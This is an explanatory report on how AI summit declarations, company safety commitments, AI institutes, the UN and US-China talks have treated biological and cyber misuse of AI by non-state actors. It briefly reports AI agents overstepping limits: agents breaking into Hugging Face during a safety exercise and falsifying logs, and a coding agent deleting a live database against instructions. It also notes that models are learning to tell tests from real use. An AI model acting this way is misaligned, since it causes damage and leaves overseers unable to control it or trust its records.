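# Should international AI safety frameworks cover biological and cyber misuse by non-state actors?

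## What the disagreement is about

Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence at AI summits, at the United Nations and in bilateral talks. One danger is that a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a single person could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. International frameworks already address this danger, although asking whether they should cover it suggests that they don't. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the statement from the first AI summit, 28 countries and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about AI risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The countries included the United States, China and India.

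The dispute is over what to do with a subject that international frameworks already cover. Governments could leave the coverage as it is, give it more force, move it to a smaller, separate agreement, or drop it in favour of something they think matters more. In 2023 the governments wrote of "intentional misuse" without saying whose, and that gap bears on the choice. The British hosts were more specific in their published scope for the meeting, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), where they wrote that they wanted to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors".

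### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a biology paper and draft a letter. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, and some people object to that. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" in 2023 as "an undefinable moving-target term" that takes existing models out of regulators' view, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

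It is also unclear how broad the category of "frontier AI" is, and this matters a good deal for biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, excludes AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as too narrow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, classes AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with international contributors, defines frontier AI to include leading models in specialised fields. An agreement on "frontier AI" might therefore cover biological design tools or exclude them, depending on who drafts it.

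*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A *non-state actor* is a person or group not acting for a government, but it can be hard to tell who fits that definition. Bengio and colleagues report that both criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" use AI in their operations, and "associated" can mean anything from being paid by a government to being tolerated by one.

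*Loss of control* is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must be outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system that resisted its operators for a weekend before they shut it down would meet only the first definition. Two officials using different definitions can therefore agree on the events and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

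*Uplift* is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only other tools, such as the internet, and comparing how they do on the same task. In a hypothetical study where 20 in 100 people succeed with a search engine and 23 in 100 succeed with the model, the uplift is three percentage points, however alarming the model's answers look. Uplift depends on the baseline, so a new model may add a lot compared with a search engine and almost nothing compared with last year's free model.

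Much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful ends. Knowledge of software flaws is the clearest example. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, in The Straits Times, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model that helps approved security professionals find unknown flaws so they can fix them. The same information would help an attacker. Developers therefore rely on *safeguards*, measures that prevent or detect harmful use, instead of removing the ability.

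Safeguards work best when the model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch requests and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Open-weight models also have benefits, particularly for researchers and companies with little money.

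### One hospital, four causes

Suppose that a large hospital's computers stop working one night, and investigators trace the failure to an AI model. A criminal gang may have used the model to break in for a ransom. A foreign intelligence service may have used it in much the same way to find out what it could switch off in a war. It is also possible that nobody meant to harm the hospital. A developer may have given an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) a security exercise, and the agent may have left the test environment and entered the hospital's network while trying to finish the task. Or the hospital's own technician may have asked an agent to do routine maintenance, and the agent may have wiped the patient database by mistake.

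The runaway agent is less far-fetched than it was a few years ago. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. The maintenance blunder also has a precedent. The World Internet Conference cites an agent on a coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause changes. It is debatable whether that agent malfunctioned or disobeyed, and it will often be about as hard to tell an accident from a loss of control.

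Only the gang is a case of misuse by a non-state actor. The intelligence service is also misusing the model, but a government that signs an agreement about spies promises to restrain itself. Much of the appeal of an agreement confined to non-state actors is that governments promise only to restrain others. The remedy for the runaway agent is better containment by its developer, and the remedy for the wiped database is ordinary engineering care and perhaps a lawsuit.

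Experts classify AI incidents differently. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that incidents are either accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI. Her division puts attacks by criminal gangs and state spies in the same category. An agreement on non-state misuse would separate them, but a hospital under attack can't tell whether the attacker is a gang or a state, or whether a person is involved at all.

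An outbreak of disease would raise the same problem of attribution, except that a person would have to do the laboratory work. RAND, an American policy research organisation, judged in 2025 that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and practical skill, according to The Straits Times. A biological counterpart to the runaway agent is therefore harder to picture, and the biological debate is mostly about people.

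### Naming, testing and duties

People who say that a framework "covers" a risk may mean very different things by it. The weakest form is to name the risk in a text. The Bletchley Declaration is a *declaration* in the usual diplomatic sense, a political statement that governments endorse and that creates no legal duty. Naming still does some work, since officials can point to the words later when they want money or a place on an agenda. Governments can also do less than this. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contained the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current US administration's name for AI.)

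A stronger form is joint testing, in which governments test models together, or at least use methods similar enough that they can use each other's results. For biological and cyber misuse, this means measuring how much a model can help an attacker and how well its safeguards hold. The US and China are still some way from this. Bessent expects the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to a direct quote in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That goes further than naming a risk, but each country would still do its own testing.

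The strongest form is a duty, where a government accepts that it must do something, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before release or telling other governments about a serious incident. Duties involve *verification*, which means checking that a party does what it promised. They also tend to lead to changes in domestic law. For example, the United States and China plan a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one alerts the other.

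Few countries are ready for a new duty to report AI misuse. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most of the 24 would have little existing reporting system to build on.

How strongly a framework can address misuse also depends on what kind of framework it is. Summit declarations are quick to write and can gather dozens of governments, but by themselves they can do little more than name misuse as a risk. United Nations processes include nearly every state and can, given time, produce obligations. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, as its foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bilateral talks involve few parties and can go into detail.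 The most important are between the US and China, which agreed in September 2026 to what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *AI institutes* are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Networks of these institutes are well suited to joint testing but cannot bind their governments.

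### Four positions

One camp wants a single framework for all frontier risks, covering both misuse and loss of control. The British government took this approach in 2023, when it made those two risks the focus of the first summit. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent suggested something similar when he said the US–China talks could cover both uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Supporters argue that the same few models pose both dangers and that the same testers will have to examine them.

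Others would start with a narrow agreement on non-state misuse and leave harder subjects for later. No government wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon, so even rivals have something to agree on. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urges Washington to seek common ground with Beijing on stopping AI models from helping "bad actors" get biological or chemical weapons and from facilitating cyberattacks.

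A third view is that the tools already exist. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, and national criminal law covers hacking. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's commentary on the survey by Bengio and colleagues, describes a "realistic possibility" that biological AI governance will become a separate track that draws on the BWC, as a forecast rather than a recommendation. Some who would leave the matter to national law object to international rules in principle, and President Trump has said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

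The remaining camp thinks that summits have focused too much on catastrophes that may never come, and too little on harms such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, or on poorer countries' access to the technology. The British hosts of the 2023 summit left those three harms to other international bodies and to national governments, and critics called the summit's focus too narrow.

### The questions of fact

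The disagreement is partly about values, mainly whose harms should come first, and no experiment will settle that part. But each side also relies on factual claims that could turn out to be false.

The case for any special effort on biological weapons depends on uplift, meaning how much AI increases people's ability to make them. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, could not determine how large that uplift is. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices make such weapons, but it remained unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still held people back. If those barriers are high, existing controls on laboratories and pathogens may achieve most of what an AI agreement would be meant to do.

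Nobody seriously doubts that AI helps cyberattackers, because criminals already use it. It is uncertain whether AI helps defenders as much, and whether they can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them. The answer could differ between a bank and a small-town hospital.

Gangs don't sign international agreements, so an agreement can affect them only through something a state can control, such as a developer, a laboratory supplier or a police force. States have less control once a capable open-weight model is on private computers, and how much they keep is partly a technical question. This problem weakens the case for both narrow and broad agreements.

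Those who want one framework and those who want two also disagree about how far the same tests and safeguards can address both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. That would undermine a test for biological misuse as much as a test for loss of control. But a filter that refuses a terrorist's question would not contain an agent that has escaped its test environment. Those with other priorities also need to show that work on weapons and hackers reduces the time available for everything else, since governments that learn to test models for one kind of harm might become better at finding others.

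## What the AI summits have said about biological and cyber misuse

Governments have issued statements at four AI summits since 2023. Only the statement ministers agreed in Seoul in May 2024, which China did not sign, mentions that AI might help non-state actors make weapons. No summit statement has been as specific about cyberattacks. Governments dropped both subjects from the main text in Paris in 2025 and left them out again in New Delhi in 2026, although by then companies and government testing bodies had taken up much of the work on them.

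The table compares the main texts, including a code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, published two days before the first summit.

| Text | Biology | Cyber | Non-state actors | Loss of control | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Yes, as weapons | Yes, as attacks | Yes | In part (models that copy themselves) | G7 countries and the EU |
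| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | As "biotechnology" | As "cybersecurity" | No | Yes | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | No | No | No | No | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes, as weapons | No | Yes | Yes | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | No | Only to protect the models | No | No | 16 companies in May 2024, 20 by December 2025 |
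| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | 88 countries and international organisations at 21 February 2026, including the US, UK and China |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government gave the first AI summit a narrow subject. Its October 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, named misuse of AI by non-state actors as a focus, with cyberattacks as an example. The summit's published scope described misuse as a "bad actor" getting AI's help with biological attacks, cyberattacks, dangerous technologies or interference with critical systems.

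The declaration is vaguer. In the text the UK government published, the concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology applies to "unintended issues of control" as well as intentional misuse, so it covers a model that does something unintended in a laboratory as well as a terrorist who uses one. The text doesn't mention weapons, terrorists or criminals. A government worried about other countries' hackers and one worried about terrorists could both endorse it without settling whose misuse they meant.

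The declaration also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" whose harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A biological design tool could therefore be covered if it were dangerous enough, even though the British discussion paper had excluded AlphaFold.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' notes from separate first-day discussions of misuse and loss of control. In the misuse discussion, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar models already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the risk to grow. By contrast, participants in the loss-of-control discussion, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, found current systems "relatively easily controlled" and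 thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build one that substantially evaded human oversight.

Participants at Champagne's table asked for safeguards, testing and joint work by governments. Those at Teo's table discussed a less immediate danger but made a more drastic suggestion, raising the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development. Their confidence about control looks less justified after agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Participants at another table, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, singled out misuse as the reason for concern about open models.

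*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, described the summit's first category of risk as misuse "primarily among non-state actors" and identified biosecurity as a common focus of international governance. That label fits the scope the hosts set for the summit better than it fits the declaration, which doesn't use the term "non-state actors".

The governments promised little action. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, to build their own risk-based policies while accepting that national approaches might differ, and to support an international network of scientific research. They placed the main responsibility for safety testing on developers. The clearest result was a plan for two more summits. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual one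 within six months, and France agreed to host a full one after that.

The G7 had already been more explicit. Its Hiroshima Process code of conduct, published on 30 October 2023, before the first summit began, lists voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 asked developers to pay attention to how their systems could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. It also asked them to consider offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code therefore included nearly everything that later summit texts covered piecemeal. But it came from a small group of allies, who addressed it to companies, so no government took on a duty of its own.

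### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain made innovation and inclusivity aims of the second summit, alongside safety. Governments issued three texts there, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Companies made a separate set of promises.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the highest-level of these texts on 21 May. It contains nothing about biology, cyberattacks, non-state actors or loss of control. The leaders backed the G7 code, took note of the companies' promises and annexed a statement of intent on safety science. There they planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor AI incidents and, where appropriate, create tests together. Those plans could easily support work on misuse, but the leaders didn't say which dangers they wanted to test for.

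The next day, the ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model could give non-state actors meaningful help in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC and Resolution 1540.

The passage is heavily qualified. The ministers said only that the risk "could" arise, and the help has to be meaningful. They referred to models "without appropriate mitigations", so a model with strong safeguards might raise no concern even if it had been trained on a lot of biology. They did not mention that a government might use a model in a secret weapons programme, and they recognised the risk without committing to any specific action. Even so, the passage is more useful to a tester than Bletchley's reference to "biotechnology", because it describes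 someone outside government trying to make or obtain a weapon, and a tester can measure how much a model would help that person.

The ministers wrote nothing comparable about cyberattacks. They mentioned "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks", but that concerns attacks on the AI model, and their reference to "foreseeable uses and misuses" is too general to show that they meant cyberattacks. Most of the same governments had named cybersecurity six months earlier, and the statement contains no explanation for the change. This is conjecture, but the ministers may have been relying on existing law. States have agreed to give up biological and chemical weapons and to keep them from others, whereas many states run hacking operations and may have found a sentence about cyberattacks harder to draft.

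The ministers addressed loss of control in a separate passage, which recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. The passage on weapons doesn't use the word "propensity", presumably because a terrorist supplies the intention and the model needs only the ability. A model that evades its operators has to be disposed to do so, so testers also have to measure its propensity, which is probably harder to measure than its capability.

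China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement, as the law firm Freshfields noted. Chinese officials, academics and company representatives did attend in person and took part in that day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with China, are also missing from the list of Seoul signatories. Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

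China has endorsed a summit text that names biotechnology and cybersecurity, but not the one that names non-state actors and biological weapons. Its absence does not show that it objected to the words on weapons. The British account contains no reason for the absence, and the ministers covered many other subjects, including copyright, energy use and cooperation between AI safety institutes. China is also a party to the BWC.

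The ministers also wanted to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe.

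### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day at Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them. Zhipu.ai therefore made promises about severe risks even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

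The promises are about procedure. Each company agreed to assess its frontier models' risks, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework along these lines before the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, contains no reference to biological weapons or to cyberattacks by users. It includes cybersecurity only as a way to protect unreleased models from theft. Theft matters for misuse because someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's monitoring.

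The commitments let the companies choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and change their approach later if they explain why. The thresholds should also align with international agreements to which their home governments belong, which could include the BWC. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international survey of AI safety research, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

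The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted four additional signatories, for a total of 20. That month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists only twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. The original signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

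The companies that did publish policies were far more specific than the text they had signed. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyber misuse if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Only about five deal directly with a model that escapes control or acts with great autonomy, although several more cover AI that speeds up AI research. Meta and the Emirati company G42 limited their policies to biological or chemical threats and cyber threats. Companies thus addressed misuse, including the cyber misuse that ministers had left out, more consistently than any other part of the Seoul agenda.

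The companies did not agree on how to measure the risk. OpenAI asked whether a model would give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. G42 considered a person with only introductory experience of biology, while Anthropic considered someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft used several levels, from low to critical, which depend partly on the attacker's training. One model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. With a 2021 baseline, a developer might also have to add safeguards against help that people could already get free from another developer's model.

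Most of the twelve company policies include the promise to stop in the extreme case. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. No outside body can enforce the Seoul commitments against a company that rewrites its policy.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit with India and gave it a much wider subject. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It also records the first discussion of AI's energy use at a summit. On safety, the participants commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. The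 statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, non-state actors or loss of control.

The ministers at Seoul had wanted proposals by the Paris summit for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris statement contains no proposal and sets no new date for one.

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs. China and India signed, but Britain and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons.

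Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported that a British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability the same day. Taken at face value, this explanation means Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little to address subjects like biological and cyber misuse, which Britain had put at the centre of the first summit.

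The American government didn't give its reasons for not signing the statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treated the objection to that language as widespread speculation. Vice President JD Vance made the administration's general attitude plain when he warned delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also told them that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*, a transcript of the speech.

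None of this shows that the United States opposed cooperation against biological weapons. The Paris text did not address the subject, and the previous US administration had signed the Seoul passage. RUSI noted that, besides the two countries that refused, several others from the Bletchley process had not signed by the end of the day. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are absent from the Canadian list.

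### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the fourth summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including those two, China and the EU, had endorsed the summit's declaration as of 21 February 2026.

The participants endorsed a text about spreading the benefits of AI. Its seven themes include affordable access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", they wrote that understanding "the potential security aspects" remained important, and recognised the value of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary library of technical resources and tests. "Security aspects" might include an attacker's use of AI, but the participants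 explicitly recognised only "security in AI systems", which is a different problem. They did not mention biology, cyberattacks, non-state actors or loss of control.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a revised draft of 10 February, nine days before the meeting, already had the same wording on secure and trusted AI as the final text. Negotiators therefore did not remove biological and cyber misuse at the last minute, though an earlier version may have contained more.

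Developers made separate promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which covered sharing aggregated data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages and local settings. Better testing in many languages could also help prevent misuse, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But the companies did not add to their Seoul promises about severe risks.

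Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, saying it did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The New Delhi declaration addresses them no more fully, but Britain endorsed it. British ministers may have decided by then that a summit declaration was the wrong place for those questions, or national security may have been only part of their reason for refusing in Paris.

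Endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the passages on misuse disappeared, but there is little evidence that governments had to drop the subject to attract more signatures. The Seoul ministers' statement had the most specific passage on misuse, and most of the Bletchley countries still endorsed it. The hosts also changed, and France and India wanted summits about other subjects. Nobody has yet tested how many of 88 governments would refuse to endorse a sentence on non-state actors and biological weapons.

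### The institutes change their names

While governments were removing misuse from the summit texts, some were making it a larger part of their testing bodies' work. The leaders' annex at Seoul led to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

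The two best-known members had dropped "safety" from their names earlier. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on what it called demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Both governments had refused to sign in Paris, and they chose similar priorities for their institutes within four months.

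The British institute continued the rest of its work. AISI lists misuse first among its testing priorities, meaning chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities. It also tests for effects on society, whether agents might limit human oversight and how strong safeguards are. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, as well as funding for research on loss of control. The institute therefore works on both of the dangers that the British government chose for Bletchley, misuse and loss of control.

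The institutes have also done some of the joint testing that the leaders at Seoul had in mind. In July 2025 AISI announced an international exercise on how to test AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Technical staff thus took up cyber misuse again as a practical problem, after ministers had left it out at Seoul and all the participants had left it out at Paris. They could work on it without a new declaration, but they could not commit their governments to act on what they found.

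### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Its choice of subject will matter because each host so far has largely decided what the governments discuss. The Swiss government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris statement, so it has already accepted the passage on non-state actors and biological weapons and could propose restoring it. It would then have to decide whether to add cyberattacks, whether to revive the thresholds that ministers never delivered, and whether to seek the Chinese endorsement that was missing in 2024. It will also have to consider how much to leave to the UN meetings and the US–China talks, where governments now discuss some of the same dangers.

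## What the United Nations and the US–China talks have done

Governments have also discussed AI misuse at the United Nations and in talks between Washington and Beijing. In both, the clearest statements about biological weapons, terrorists and criminals have come from individuals, among them the head of an AI company and the US Treasury Secretary. The texts governments have published are vaguer. In September 2026 the United States and China each set out what they had agreed on AI, and neither appears to have mentioned non-state actors.

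### The Security Council

The Security Council could do more about misuse than any other UN body. It can bind every member state, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. The Council's mandate is international peace and security, so it can discuss both armies and terrorist groups. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

Britain held the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, warned members that terrorists, criminals and governments could use AI maliciously. The Council discussed AI again in December 2024 and September 2025. Members gave speeches at these meetings but passed no resolution on AI.

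Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the Council has followed the rest of the UN on AI. She traces the UN's work to 2013, when a human rights investigator raised the problem of weapons that select their own targets. Diplomats began discussing these weapons the next year under a treaty on inhumane weapons, but they still have no binding agreement. The UN's oldest debate on AI is therefore about what governments do with their own weapons, and it barely addresses misuse by a gang or a lone individual.

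On 23 September 2026 the Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named misuse and loss of control as two major risks and gave biological weapons as his example of misuse. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted agreements narrow enough for all countries to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to verify each other's commitments, and asked for common tests and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents.

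*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) presents Amodei's proposals as a sequence, with the ban first, verification next and the alert system last. If governments followed that order, they would have to trust each other to observe the ban until they could verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the proposal most useful against cyberattacks, asking for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities. A hospital could use such a warning whoever the attacker was. Yoshua Bengio, attending as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed catastrophic misuse alongside loss of control and the concentration of power. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which any reporting system would need.

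Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council an example of safeguards hindering defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open model from China instead, Roytburg reports. This was one incident, and Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, which his company distributes. Still, a rule requiring developers to refuse every request that resembles an attack would also block some requests from defenders.

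The governments spoke mostly about who should oversee AI. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology companies could not be left to protect the public, and that his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

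In the reports by Xinhua, Hürriyet Daily News and Roytburg, no government takes up Amodei's proposed ban on AI for biological weapons, and the Council makes no decision. This is weak evidence that governments dislike the idea, since news reports leave out most of what diplomats say at such meetings. Kratsios's position also doesn't rule out a resolution on misuse. Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce their own laws, and the Council could ask for something similar on AI without creating a global regulator. It is unclear whether Washington would accept that.

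Pakistan's foreign minister raised a different objection, warning that governments must not use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of US controls on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

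The suspicion is older than that organisation. When Dwan was helping to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, some developing countries asked whether "safety" was a way of keeping them from a powerful technology. They feared another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Efforts to keep AI from non-state actors raise the same worry, because a government that tries to keep a model from terrorists will probably restrict who can download it or buy the chips to run it. Companies and universities in poorer countries may then lose access too. However, Dwan now sees more agreement that countries need to discuss safety and risk management.

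### The General Assembly, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot bind states on AI. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions limited to civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping countries build up their AI capacity. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI that December, by a recorded vote.

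That limit does not exclude misuse by non-state actors, at least on paper, because a terrorist group is not an army. A state's biological weapons programme or military hacking unit would fall outside both texts. The March resolution recognises that people may design or use AI maliciously, though it treats the result mainly as an obstacle to development. In practice, a diplomat who doesn't want to discuss biological weapons in a development debate can say that weapons belong in a disarmament forum, even when the person making the weapon has no connection to any government.

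In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for AI, again limited to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess existing research. It is separate from the *International AI Safety Report*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, academics and campaigners.

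The panel published a report shortly before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) carried UN News interviews with the panel's two co-chairs, who stressed different dangers. Bengio said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or "due to malicious users". Maria Ressa, a journalist, called information integrity "the core of the battle".

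The two ambassadors who co-chaired the Dialogue focused on subjects further from weapons. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia worried about AI in "the wrong hands", but his examples were coercion, propaganda and the erosion of trust in governments. Egriselda López of El Salvador spoke about public services and the gap between countries with and without strong research and infrastructure. Of the four people interviewed, only Bengio brought up catastrophic harm from malicious users. The interviews took place before the meeting, so they show the organisers' concerns but not what governments concluded.

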